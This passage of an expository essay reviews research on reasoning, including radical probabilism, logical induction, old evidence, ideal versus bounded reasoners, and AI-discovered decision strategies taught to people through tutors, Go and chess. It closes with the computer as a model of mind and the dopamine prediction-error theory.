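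Jeffrey's rule starts instead from her new probabilities for the two actors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she thought it 95 per cent likely that Olivier had loved the actress Vivien Leigh and 5 per cent likely that Gielgud had. Before the recording, the probability that the reader had loved Leigh was 50 per cent. Afterwards it is

0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14.

The rule works as long as the voice gave her no new information about either man's feelings. In a 1965 book, Jeffrey argued against relying only on the textbook rule. His view that learning need not rest on anything certain is known as radical probabilism.

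In a later essay, *Radical Probabilism*, Demski connects this view to logical induction through an imaginary debate. A defender of the textbook rule argues that the listener must at least be certain of having had a particular experience. Jeffrey's side replies that hearing and memory are noisy at every stage, so no stage produces certainty. The defender then points out that an engineer can decide where a machine's observations begin and have the machine treat them as certain. This is a fair reply about machines but a weaker one about people, who recognise a friend's handwriting without knowing how.

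Demski trusts a change of belief only if it comes from a good process of thinking. This condition guards against misreading radical probabilism as permission to grow more confident in any hunch. He conceded to a reader that the condition does not follow from the axioms and is his own interpretation of them.

### Mercury and the problem of old evidence

Long before 1915, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory can explain. Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the difference, and physicists counted this strongly in its favour. Bayes' rule seems to forbid that. The probability of a theory H given evidence E is

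P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ P(E).

If everyone is already certain of the evidence E, then P(E given H) and P(E) are both 1, so E does not change the probability of the hypothesis H. The philosopher Clark Glymour made this objection in 1980.

The problem of old evidence does not arise for an ideal Bayesian, who has tracked the probability of every possible theory, including general relativity, from the start. Human scientists have to think of the theory first. Daniel Garber and Jeffrey both suggested in 1983 that the physicists had learned a logical fact, namely that the new theory implied the old observation. One might therefore have expected a good account of logical uncertainty to solve the problem.

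Demski finds that logical induction makes the problem of old evidence worse in one respect. By 1915, a share that paid a dollar if Mercury's extra shift was real already cost a dollar, so a trader that arrived with general relativity could make nothing by buying it. He describes a workaround that he credits to Sam Eisenstat. Other traders can bet in advance on a method for finding theories, for example that whichever simple theory fits all the known facts will predict well. If such bets have paid off in the past, those traders have money to put behind general relativity's next prediction, so Mercury's shift supports the new theory only indirectly.

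The AI researcher Richard Ngo nonetheless thinks logical induction is a major step towards a formal account of science. At any time, most possible theories, like most possible traders, have not yet been considered. A theory can concentrate on surprising predictions in one field. Several theories can also be true together, whereas the hypotheses in a Bayesian calculation are mutually exclusive and their probabilities must add up to 100 per cent. Ngo suggests that a trader's wealth is something like the degree of truth in its model of the world.

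He also sees where the comparison fails. Scientists give a theory more credit for predicting a result than for explaining one they already had, since somebody may have overfitted the theory to the known facts. But they give some credit for an explanation, while a trader in the market earns nothing for one. Wealth is also an awkward measure of truth. The trader that profited from "A or B" had no model of the world, and if a successful trader split its money among ten near-copies of itself, each copy would be a tenth as rich but just as accurate.

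For a person judging an idea, the practical advice from all this is to trust a prediction written down beforehand more than an explanation found afterwards. The case for held-out data supports the same advice with much less theory.

### Evidence that the lessons help

The evidence that knowing about logical induction improves anyone's reasoning consists of readers' own reports. One wrote that Demski's essay had eventually led them to give up Bayesianism as a foundation for reasoning. Another said it had taken them from complete darkness about the theory to a heavy fog. A third concluded that their own mind ran on something equivalent to a logical inductor, which can't be literally true because the algorithm is far too slow. These comments show that some readers found the essay enlightening, but none described a forecast or decision that it had improved. Demski wrote in *Radical Probabilism*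 that he didn't have the feeling "that very many people have received the update".

*Comparing Human Predictions from Expert Advice to On-line Optimization Algorithms* (Xia, Zhu and Griffiths, 2023) might seem to offer firmer support. In its experiment, 120 people predicted whether a stock would rise or fall on each of ten days. They saw the predictions of five advisers and how often each had been right so far. The researchers compared people's choices with those of six algorithms. In one, called multiplicative weights, every adviser starts with a weight of 1, which falls by a fixed share, say 40 per cent, after each mistake. The algorithm then chooses "up" with a probability equal to the share of the total weight held by the advisers who say "up". If two advisers with perfect records say "up" and three with two mistakes each say "down", it chooses "up" 65 per cent of the time.

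This algorithm fitted people's choices best. With the penalty for mistakes adjusted to the data, its choices clearly differed from those of the participants as a group on only one of the 40 days across the four versions of the task. A method based on each adviser's rate of correct answers differed on five, and one that ignored past records differed on 17.

Logical induction is related to this algorithm because it also gives more influence to sources that have done well. But Xia and colleagues taught participants nothing, and they analysed which algorithm people resembled, not whether resembling it helped them. In three of the four versions, all five advisers had equally good records by the end, so none was best. In one of these, the stock rose for five days and then fell for five. One adviser said "up" every day, three always said "down" and the fifth nearly always said "down". On the sixth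 day, when the stock first fell, the algorithm with a 40 per cent penalty would have been about 73 per cent likely to follow the adviser who always said "up".

The researchers also compared the algorithms with the group's choices, not each person's. If each person follows a different fixed rule, the group can look, on average, like one person choosing at random in the right proportions. If people do weigh advisers by their records without training, teaching them to do so would help less.

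### From ideal agents to advice

Without direct evidence, the case for these lessons depends on an argument: an ideal reasoner does a certain thing more than people do, and reasoners improve by coming closer to the ideal, so people should do more of it. Some people have adopted decision theory as a guide to life on much the same grounds.

Yudkowsky tells a story about himself that shows how this can go wrong. He was arguing about AI and religion with a man at a party, and the man suggested that they agree to disagree. Yudkowsky told him that they couldn't, because of a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. Aumann proved that two ideal reasoners who start from the same probabilities can't end up with different ones if each knows the other's present probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Two strangers at a party meet none of these conditions, so the theorem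 gave the man no reason to change his mind.

The philosopher Jennifer Carr, in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, defends the study of ideal reasoners but denies that people always improve by coming closer to them. A common objection to ideal rules is that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. Carr replies that what a person "can" do depends on which facts one holds fixed. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. It is also true that, given that it is 5.40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Similarly, a person ought to believe everything that follows from her evidence, but given that she can't, she ought to do something more modest.

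The library example also shows the danger of copying an ideal. A perfect borrower never pays a fine because she is never late. Someone with an overdue book who imitates her by not paying becomes a worse borrower.

Something similar can happen with probabilities. Suppose a student has misread a table and is 90 per cent sure that 496,829 is prime, but only 10 per cent sure that no number between 600 and 700 divides it. An ideal reasoner would never hold both opinions, because a prime has no such divisors. The student could make her opinions consistent by raising the second probability to 90 per cent. She would then be like the ideal reasoner in that one respect, but she would be badly wrong about both claims instead of one. Lowering the first probability would have been better, but she can't work out which one to change from consistency alone.

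Julia Staffel, another philosopher, holds that reasoners improve as they approach the ideal, if we measure the distance properly. On her account, as Carr describes it, someone is better off if each of her probabilities is at least as close to the ideal reasoner's as it was before, and some are closer. The student's case isn't a counterexample, since her second probability moved away from the correct value of zero. But to follow Staffel's standard deliberately, the student would need to know roughly where the ideal probabilities lie, and then she could just adopt them.

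Carr rejects even this version. She discusses an imaginary Lagrange who reads the axioms of arithmetic and immediately concludes that every whole number is the sum of four squares (23, for example, is 9 + 9 + 4 + 1). This is a real theorem, so an ideal reasoner would be certain of it, but most people would still call the leap irrational. Carr's explanation is that people need to be able to trust each other's conclusions, so a community settles on a small set of steps that its members recognise and disapproves of others, even some that never lead to error.

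If the rules for real people are partly a matter of convention, one can fairly ask how the ideal helps them. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar complaint about political philosophy, saying that a hiker can compare two mountains without knowing which mountain is the tallest in the world. Carr answers that only ideal rules don't depend on convention or on which human failings one chooses to excuse. People usually excuse someone for slow arithmetic but not for overrating their own driving, and she finds no sharp line between the two kinds of failing. Her reply is a good reason for philosophers to study the ideal, but it supports advice only indirectly, because she also thinks a theory for real people needs psychology and facts about which rules their community has settled on.

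Logical induction is a more realistic ideal than standard probability theory because it allows for a reasoner who has not yet finished thinking. It does not account for the limits of a human brain or the short time a person may have to think. Other researchers start from those limits and look for the strategies that work best within them.

Ngo used to doubt that such ideals had much bearing on real minds. In 2018 he thought intelligence was more like evolutionary fitness than momentum. Momentum has a simple, exact equation, but an animal's fitness doesn't, because it depends on the animal's whole body and environment. If intelligence is like fitness, a simple theory of perfect reasoning might leave out most of what makes people reason well or badly. Critics replied that biologists do have successful mathematical theories of evolution, even though they can't calculate a particular animal's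 fitness.

He has since written that he changed his position "dramatically" and now holds something very close to the view he had criticised. When a reader asked him to explain the change, he couldn't fully do so, so it adds little to the argument on either side. Even if intelligence does resemble momentum, the advice doesn't follow. Cyclists obey the laws of motion even if they have never heard of them, and studying those laws would not teach them to ride.

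## Decision strategies discovered by machines and taught to people

Logical induction gives a reasoner as much time as it needs, but a person choosing a mortgage may have one evening. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths (the co-author of *Algorithms to Live By*) developed resource-rational analysis for reasoners like her. It treats each step of thinking as an action with a cost, and looks for the strategy that does best after subtracting those costs. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, define the value of a strategy, for a given mind in a given situation, as

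expected benefit of the decision − expected cost of the thinking.

The resource-rational strategy is the one with the highest value among those the person can actually carry out.

This definition answers the objection that ideal rules are useless to people with limited abilities, because the comparison includes only rules that people can follow. Carr said that a person who can't believe everything that follows from her evidence ought to do something more modest, and the definition specifies what that is.

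### Paying to look

Researchers can't watch people think, so they use a game in which each click to reveal information stands in for a step of thought. Most of the experiments in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (Callaway, Jain and colleagues, 2022) used a version in which a player moves a spider through a web of 12 hidden rewards. The player picks one of three directions, takes two steps, and then chooses between two ends, so there are six routes. The first reward is ±$2 or ±$4, the second ±$4 or ±$8, and the last ±$24 or ±$48, with the four values at each step equally likely. Before moving, the player can click on any location to see its reward, for $1 a click.

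Some simple strategies have these average scores:

| Strategy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Pick a route without looking | $0 |
| Look at the three first steps and follow the best | −$0.4 |
| Look at all 12 locations | $33.3 |
| Look at all six ends | $37.0 |
| Look at the ends one by one, stopping at a 48 | $39.7 |

A player who looks at everything does worse than one who ignores half the web. If the best end she has seen is worth $24, another look costs $1 and has a one in four chance of gaining her another $24, for an average gain of $6. Once she finds an end worth $48, she should stop, because no other end can beat it. The best possible strategy earns only about $0.3 more than this, mainly by checking the nearer steps when several ends are tied.

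The best strategy depends on the fee. If a look cost $10, she would do better to accept the first end that showed a gain, earning about $15 on average instead of the $10 from holding out for a 48. Players know the fee in the game, but someone thinking about a mortgage has no equivalent figure for a minute of thought. Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that click fees only approximate the effort of planning, and that people may also plan in ways that clicks don't reveal.

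Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) found that people playing this game without help adapt their planning to the situation roughly as the optimal model does, although they depart from it systematically. Any teaching therefore has to improve on habits that are already fairly sensible.

### From a solved game to written instructions

To find the best strategy, a computer needs a model of what the player can look up, what each look costs and how likely each result is. It then works backwards from the cases where the player has seen everything and can only move. It uses the values of those cases to work out whether one more look is worthwhile when she has seen slightly less, and repeats this until it reaches the start. With 12 locations and four possible values for each, there are more than 16 million ways to fill the web, too many for a person to work through. *Boosting human decision-making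 with AI-generated decision aids* (Becker, Skirzyński and colleagues, 2022) points out that finding the best strategy for a decision takes more work than finding the best option. But many people can use a strategy once a computer has found it.

The computer's solution is an enormous table that lists what to do in every situation. Skirzyński and colleagues wrote a program, AI-Interpret, to turn it into a short rule. The program starts from 64 recorded runs of the optimal strategy, groups similar clicks together, and searches for a brief logical description of them. If no such description earns at least 70 per cent of what the full strategy earns, the program discards the group that fits worst and tries again. The researchers then translated the rule by hand into a flowchart of plain questions, such as whether the last value seen was a 48.

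Simplifying a strategy can lower its score. In simulations, the flowchart's rule earned 98 per cent of the optimal score when the large rewards were at the ends, and 94 per cent when they were at the start. It earned only 75 per cent when rewards were equally large everywhere, because the best strategy for that version is complicated.

### Help that stays on the screen

Skirzyński and colleagues tested the flowcharts on people recruited online. The table shows the median score in each group as a share of the optimal score.

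| Location of the large rewards | People analysed | Without flowchart | With flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the ends | 157 | 83% | 92% |
| At the start | 146 | 76% | 81% |
| Equal everywhere | 119 | 43% | 67% |

The difference in the middle row was not statistically significant. Most people look at the nearest rewards first anyway, so a flowchart with that instruction adds little. Flowcharts helped most in the last version, where people's intuitions work poorly, even though the rule taught there was the furthest from optimal.

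In another experiment, with 440 people, the flowchart users outscored people who got feedback on their moves. But the flowchart users had the strategy in front of them in every round, while the others had to work one out. The researchers also paid the flowchart users for following the chart and the others for their scores. The experiments show that people can read and follow the charts, but not whether anyone learned to plan, because the researchers never took the charts away.

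Flowcharts are also tedious, because the user has to think of a possible click and then check whether the chart allows it. Becker and colleagues wrote a second program that turns the rule into a list of steps. They asked 42 people to follow either the steps or a flowchart. People with the steps complied 85 per cent of the time and finished a round in 21 seconds, compared with 69 per cent and 32 seconds for those with a flowchart.

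They then tried the steps on two more realistic tasks, with 109 people who were free to ignore the advice. In one task, people chose among three mortgages. Each had one interest rate for the first year, another for the next five and a third for the last 25, and people could look at only three of the nine rates. The advice was to look at the long-term rates. People picked the cheapest mortgage 47 per cent of the time without this advice and 81 per cent of the time with it. The other task was to plan a cheap road trip ending in a city with an airport, where hotel prices varied most. Advising people to start by checking the most distant hotels raised the average score from 237 to 276.

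The mortgage result is impressive for borrowers who have the advice on screen. Becker and colleagues say that they don't know whether people understood the advice or just followed it, and that they didn't test anyone without it afterwards.

### Tutors that people leave behind

Callaway and colleagues did have everyone play without help after ten practice rounds. Their tutor is a program that gives feedback on each click during practice. If a click is worse than the best one available, the program highlights where the player should have looked and makes her wait. The wait grows with the size of the mistake, up to 42 seconds for moving without looking at anything.

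The table compares people who had the tutor with people who practised without feedback. A score of 0 is what picking routes at random would earn, and 100 is roughly the best possible. The effect size *d*, like *g*, is the difference between the groups measured in standard deviations.

| Test without the tutor | People, all groups | Tutor | Practice only | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same game | 151 | 94 | 77 | 0.59 |
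| Longer game about flights | 297 | 75 | 58 | 0.44 |
| Longer game, a day later | 297 | 81 | 58 | 0.69 |
| Game with equal rewards everywhere | 179 | 77 | 59 | 0.61 |
| Road trip | 963 | 52 | 44 | 0.18 |

The people in the fourth row trained on that game with a tutor built for it. The others trained on the web with large rewards at the ends.

People kept the skill once the tutor was gone, and in the flight game they still had it a day later. Nobody tested people after a month. About a sixth of the flight-game group didn't come back for the second day, but drop-out rates were similar with and without the tutor.

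Other participants got the more usual kind of feedback. After a wrong move, the program told them which move they should have made, such as going left. In the web game, this worked no better than practice alone. The rewards change every round, so knowing the best move from the last round doesn't help in the next one, while knowing to look at the ends helps every time.

The road trip was the hardest test of transfer, and the effect was much smaller. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.18 means that the average tutored person did better than about 57 per cent of those who only practised. The tutored group was not significantly better than the group that got feedback on its moves. Nearly all the tutored people had learned to look at the ends first in the web game, but they looked up an airport city first on 46 per cent of the road trips, compared with 39 per cent for both the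 practice and feedback groups.

Even this result followed a strong hint. Between the practice and the test, the researchers told people that the web game was a metaphor for life and asked them to describe how its lesson might apply to planning a road trip. In the tumour experiments, a much vaguer hint made a large difference. Callaway and colleagues say that 0.18 is probably an upper limit for real life, where people would have to make the connection themselves.

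A further experiment, with 417 people, tested the two parts of the feedback separately and together. People who got both the waiting penalty and the information about where to look scored 88, compared with 76 for those who only practiced. Neither part had a significant effect by itself. This is a little discouraging for books, which can give readers information about what they should have done but can't make them wait. However, the information in this experiment was about individual clicks, and a book would normally also include the reason for the rule.

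Many people also discover the strategy without any teaching. In the first experiment, those who only practised looked at an end first in two-thirds of their test rounds. Exactly how people discover the strategy is unclear. *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery* (2025) notes that earlier models of learning from experience, when fitted to people's behaviour, found a new planning strategy less often than the people did.

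### Choosing a project

*Leveraging automatic strategy discovery to teach people how to select better projects* (Heindrich and Lieder, 2024) based its task on a real decision at an Iranian financial institution, which had to choose among five projects. Six experts could rate each project on six criteria, but people in the experiment could buy only five ratings before choosing. The fees were tiny compared with the stakes, based on an assumed cost of about $5,000 per consultation and a project value of about $10 million.

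One criterion, how ready the organisation is, counts for nearly half of a project's score, and two experts are more reliable than the others. In the strategy the program found, the decision-maker first asks one of those two experts to rate a project on that criterion. If the rating is below the maximum, the decision-maker asks about another project. If it is the maximum, the decision-maker asks the other reliable expert, and chooses the project if the two experts agree.

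The experiment divided 301 participants among this tutor, no tutor and a dummy tutor that gave random feedback. The dummy makes this an unusually good comparison because both tutored groups had similar experiences. In ten test rounds without help, people taught by the real tutor outperformed the other two groups by 0.35 and 0.31 standard deviations. Untutored people did no better than if they had asked at random, and those taught by the real tutor closed only about a quarter of the gap between asking at random and the program's own strategy.

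People learned some parts of the strategy much better than others. With the tutor, 73 per cent of first questions went to one of the reliable experts, compared with 43 per cent without it. But when an expert gave the maximum rating, the tutored group correctly sought a second opinion only 11 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the untutored group, perhaps because checking a project that already looks excellent feels like a waste of money. The test came straight after the training, so it is not known how long people retained even the parts they learned well.

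### Passing a strategy from person to person

In most of these experiments, people learned directly from the software. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a strategy can persist when people can learn only from each other. The 1,155 participants made ten moves through a network of points, collecting a reward on each link.

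A cautious player could earn at most 200 points a move, or 2,000 in total. A player who accepted three early losses of 50 points could reach links worth 400 and earn up to 2,650.

A learning program found this strategy in about five minutes, after practising on 1,000 networks. In 15 groups made up only of people, 600 participants in all, only one person discovered it, and four others learned it as a result. In another 15 groups, the first generation of eight members included three copies of the program. Each person in the later generations chose someone from the previous generation to copy, knowing the members' average scores but not which of them were machines, and then solved new networks alone.

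In nine of the 15 mixed groups, at least some people still used the strategy in the last generation, three generations after anyone had copied a machine directly, while in the other six it died out. Between 30 and 50 per cent of people in each later generation of the mixed groups could describe the strategy in writing, so many of them understood what they were doing. Each person took part for only about 14 minutes, so although some groups kept the strategy over time, nobody tested whether individuals would.

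Brinkmann and colleagues had to tune the task carefully because, in pilot experiments, people found easy strategies without the machine and couldn't learn or pass on very complicated ones. It is unclear how many real problems have strategies between these extremes.

### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have had years to learn from machines, and they can't consult one during a game. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and strong programs became available to players over the next year or so. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game.

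Researchers used another superhuman program, KataGo, to score each move. If KataGo's preferred move would win 55 per cent of the time and the player's move 52 per cent, the player loses three points out of 100. Scores had barely changed in 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 points each, and these small gains add up because a player makes 30 of the first 60 moves.

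Players also departed from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that made its sequence differ from every earlier game in their records. Before AlphaGo, these moves were about 0.6 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. After AlphaGo, they were only about 0.1 points worse.

The obvious suspicion is that players had memorised the program's openings. Shin and colleagues checked this in several ways:

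- They removed the 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the rest still showed a similar improvement.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50, by which point 99 per cent of games had become unlike any earlier one, and found improvement there too.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would be no help. Those replies had improved as well.
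- They added 600,000 moves from games between machines to the historical record, so that copied machine moves would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

Together these make pure memorisation very unlikely. Memory could still play a large role, because an unfamiliar board can contain a corner pattern the player has studied many times. A player might also remember the program's second choice. But using a remembered pattern well on an unfamiliar board takes judgement, which is much of what Go players mean by skill.

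The cause is harder to establish because every professional Go player went through the same change, which leaves no comparison group. The quality of play was flat for a long time before 2016 and rose suddenly afterwards, so explanations other than the machines are hard to believe. But we can't tell from the records whether players gained more from particular machine moves, from practising against an opponent that was always available, or from trusting tradition less.

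### Four grandmasters

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract ideas from it that chess players did not already have, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), published in 2025 as *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*. Their method finds directions in the program's internal numbers that correspond to a concept. They also checked whether another program could learn each concept, because they reasoned that a concept another program couldn't learn was unlikely to help a person.

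The researchers then showed four grandmasters a few positions illustrating the concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves. The grandmasters got better at solving positions that called for the same ideas, even though they had already spent their lives studying chess and the lesson was very short. But four people are too few to estimate the size of the benefit, and some of the improvement could come from getting used to an odd kind of puzzle. The researchers also chose test positions that fit the concepts, whereas a player in a tournament would have to notice that a concept applied.

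### Knowing when the lesson applies

Each of these tutors teaches a procedure for one kind of task, and researchers have measured whether people do that task better after training. The evidence for the tutors is therefore much stronger than the evidence for bandit advice about exploration and exploitation, which gives people a general idea and leaves them to work out what it recommends for their own choices. But because each tutor covers only one kind of task, the evidence applies to few of the decisions people make in life.

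People can keep using the procedure where it doesn't work well. In a follow-up experiment, Callaway and colleagues gave tutored participants a new environment in which looking at the ends first was not especially effective, but the participants still did it. They had not learned when to use the procedure. Callaway and colleagues think researchers should solve this problem before anyone uses such tutors in the real world. Brinkmann and colleagues' participants never faced it, because the researchers had removed the 9 per cent of networks in which the cautious strategy beat accepting losses.

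The mortgage advice has the same weakness. In that task, a typical loan with rising rates charged 0.5 per cent in the first year, 1.5 per cent for the next five and 2.5 per cent after that, while a typical loan with falling rates charged the same rates in reverse order. The falling loan is much cheaper over the full term. But a borrower who sells her house after six years would pay an average rate of 1.33 per cent on the rising loan and 1.67 per cent on the falling one. If she had learned to look only at the long-term rates, she would choose the wrong mortgage.

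Callaway and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem of far transfer by training people on the decisions they need to improve. A program for recruiters could comment on whether they look at an applicant's qualifications or gender first. Someone would still have to build a model of good hiring for the computer to solve. The researchers wrote the web game's rules and knew every reward, but an employer may never find out how the applicants she rejected would have done.

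## The computer as a model of the mind

The tutors in those experiments each taught people a procedure for one kind of task. Computing has also influenced people who never learned a procedure from it, by giving them words for what happens in their heads. A woman who says she is still "processing" bad news, or has no "bandwidth" for visitors, is describing her mind as if it were a computer.

People compared the nervous system to machines long before there were electronic computers. Descartes compared the nerves to the water pipes that worked the moving statues in royal gardens, and writers in the early twentieth century compared the brain to a telephone exchange. With computers, researchers turned the comparison into detailed theories, some of which they could test.

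### From clerks to programs

The first computers were people. During the French Revolution, the engineer Gaspard de Prony divided the work of calculating new logarithm tables among a few mathematicians, seven or eight trained analysts, and 70 or 80 unskilled workers who only added and subtracted. Charles Babbage then set out to replace the workers with machinery. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, argue that Prony's project changed how people thought about intelligence, because calculation no longer looked like a mark of genius once unskilled workers could do it.

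In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts revived the idea that thought involves calculation. They imagined a simplified neuron that either fires or doesn't. If it has two inputs and needs both of them to fire, it works as a logical "and". If either input is enough, it works as an "or". An input that prevents firing works as a "not", and a network of such neurons can work out whether any statement built from those three words is true. In 1945 John von Neumann used their simplified neurons to describe the parts of a planned electronic computer.

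Herbert Simon learned to program in the summer of 1954 and began that summer to think of people and computers as two systems that manipulate symbols. He and Allen Newell then wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs by trial and error. It used rules of thumb, such as preferring steps that reduced the difference between the current position and the goal. Before running it on a machine, they tested it by having Simon's wife, children and graduate students each act out one part of the program.

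Simon and his colleagues also copied features of the computer that they had no independent reason to expect in people. Computers then did one thing at a time, so Simon found it "natural to hypothesize the same seriality in human beings". He helped build EPAM, a model of memorising in which the amount learned was roughly proportional to the time spent.

### Metaphor, analogy and theory

By 1968 the computer had also shaped the standard account of memory. Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin proposed that sights and sounds first enter a sensory register, where most fade almost at once. A few pass into a short-term store, which loses them within about 30 seconds unless the person keeps repeating them. Repetition copies some of them into a long-term store. Atkinson and Shiffrin compared the stores to a computer's hardware, and habits such as repetition to programs a user can write.

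A statement relating memory to computers can be a metaphor, an analogy or a theory, and the three are easy to confuse. "My memory is full" is a metaphor, because the speaker borrows a word from computing without spelling out the comparison. "Memory is like a computer in having a small temporary store and a large permanent one" is an analogy, because it names the similarity and so lets a listener ask where it ends. "Information reaches the long-term store only through the short-term store" is a theory, because some observation could contradict it. In *Brains as Computers*, Brette (2022) distinguishes implicit comparisons, like the metaphor, from explicit ones, like the analogy, and finds that neuroscientists mostly use the implicit kind when they write of neural "codes" and "algorithms".

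Early experiments supported Atkinson and Shiffrin's theory. People who hear a list of words remember the first and last few best. In 1966 Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz found that when people counted for 30 seconds before recalling the list, only the advantage for the first few words remained. One would expect this if the last words had been held in a temporary store.

But in 1970 Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described a man with a brain injury who could repeat back only one or two digits, yet learned and retained new material about as well as other people. If everything had to go through the short-term store, as the theory held, he should have learned very little. Psychologists replaced that single store with a set of partly separate ones. They could do so because the theory was specific enough for a patient's results to refute it, unlike a vague statement such as "my memory is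 full".

### Do scientists' tools become their theories?

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Mind as Computer*, saw a general pattern in this history, which they named the tools-to-theories heuristic. Under this heuristic, scientists who use a tool every day begin to explain their subject in terms of it, and colleagues who also use the tool accept the explanation more readily.

Gerd Gigerenzer had first found the pattern in statistics. After psychologists adopted statistical tests, some of them began to describe hearing a faint sound as a statistical test that the mind performs. This led them to record false alarms, in which a person reports a tone when none was played. Suppose two people each report 80 per cent of faint tones, but one also reports a tone in 10 per cent of silent trials and the other in 60 per cent. An experimenter who records only the correct reports will think they hear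 equally well, and will miss how often the second person reports a tone that wasn't there.

Simon's case is a good test, because he read the 1996 paper in manuscript and replied to it. He accepted the first step, agreeing that the computer had been "the crucial new thing", but added that only people who already wondered how humans process information would have thought of using a computer to study it. He also refused to call the idea a metaphor. For Simon, a program that simulates thought is a theory in the same sense as a set of equations in physics.

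The evidence for the second step is weaker. Gigerenzer and Goldstein show that psychologists in the 1960s had good reason to dislike computers. At Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, the computer ran for 83 hours in an average week, but 56 of those hours went on debugging and maintenance, and by 1969 nobody there had used it to simulate thinking. Gigerenzer and Goldstein conclude that most psychologists accepted the idea of the mind as a computer only once personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s. Simon found this conclusion convincing.

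The dates don't fit that well. Simon estimated that the number of researchers doing this kind of psychology at his university doubled or tripled between about 1973 and 1979, but Apple sold its first computer only in 1976. Atkinson and Shiffrin had published their computer-like model in 1968. But Atkinson was already using a large shared computer to teach children to read, so his case fits the broader claim that people who use a tool are more ready to think with it. That claim is hard to test on later psychologists because nearly all of them used computers by the late 1980s, including those who rejected the comparison between minds and computers.

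A theory that began with a tool can still be true, but scientists need to check which features of the tool they have carried over. Evidence about the brain counted against the assumption that people think one step at a time. A neuron takes several thousandths of a second to respond, and a person can recognise a face in about half a second, which leaves time for only about a hundred steps in a row. No program of the 1970s could recognise a face in a hundred steps. In the 1980s David Rumelhart, James McClelland and others therefore revived neural networks, in which many simple units work at the same time and learning changes the strength of the connections between them. Today's language models descend from those networks.

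### Dopamine and the error in a prediction

A machine learning method led to an unusually successful theory of the brain. In the early 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning, in which a program corrects each prediction as soon as it makes a better one. A driver does the same if she expects to be home in 30 minutes, meets a traffic jam after five, and revises her estimate without waiting until she gets home. Sutton and Barto took the idea partly from experiments on how animals learn, so neuroscientists who later borrowed it were using an improved version of an idea from psychology.

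Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, used it to explain the activity of neurons that release the chemical dopamine. Let *V*(*t*) be the total reward an animal expects from time *t* onwards, and *r*(*t*) the reward it gets at that moment. The error in its prediction is

δ(*t*) = *r*(*t*) + γ*V*(*t* + 1) − *V*(*t*),

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. After each error, the animal adjusts its expectations by some fraction of δ.

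Suppose a light always comes on shortly before an animal gets a drop of juice worth 1, and let γ be 1 for simplicity. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the animal expects nothing just before it.

| Moment | Error before training | Error after training | Error after training if no juice comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light comes on | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Juice is due | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

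Wolfram Schultz had recorded this pattern in monkeys that learned to touch a lever for juice when a light appeared. At first, most of the dopamine neurons fired in a short burst after the juice. After several days of training, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice should have come.

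If these neurons simply signalled pleasure, they would have kept firing for the juice. Schultz and colleagues also made predictions that further recordings could contradict. For example, with several cues in a row, the burst should move to the earliest reliable one, and leaving out a middle cue should cause a drop in firing. The theory also explains an older finding called blocking, in which rats that have learned that a light means food learn nothing about a sound later added to the light. The rats already expect the food, so there is no error to learn from.

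Other scientists were slow to accept the idea. According to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, journals rejected the first paper on it seven times. In the published version, Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) also used the theory to predict people's choices in a simple card game.

Researchers have since confirmed some parts of the theory and revised others. In *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward*, Hollerman and Schultz (1998) recorded the neurons while monkeys were still learning and found that the neurons' activity tracked the error. But when the juice came early, the neurons did not show the dip that the simplest model predicted at the usual time. Modellers had to assume that an early reward cancels the expectation. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues showed that the signal can cause learning. In a blocking experiment, they switched on rats'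 dopamine neurons at the moment of the expected reward, and the rats learned about the second cue after all.

Schultz and colleagues had thought that dopamine neurons all respond in much the same way. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues reported that in mice, some of these neurons respond as if a large reward were expected and others as if a small one were, so that together they represent a range of possible outcomes. They got the idea from a newer machine-learning method. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues challenged the theory itself, arguing that dopamine prompts an animal to look back for the cause of a reward. Defenders of the original theory have replied that a fuller version of it fits the same results.

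This is strong evidence that an idea from AI can help scientists reason about the brain, but it does not show that knowing the equation helps anyone make decisions, and it does not justify self-help practices such as dopamine fasting.

### Is the brain literally a computer?

Schultz and colleagues' conclusion required only that the neurons' firing match an equation, so it does not depend on the disputed claim that the brain is a computer.

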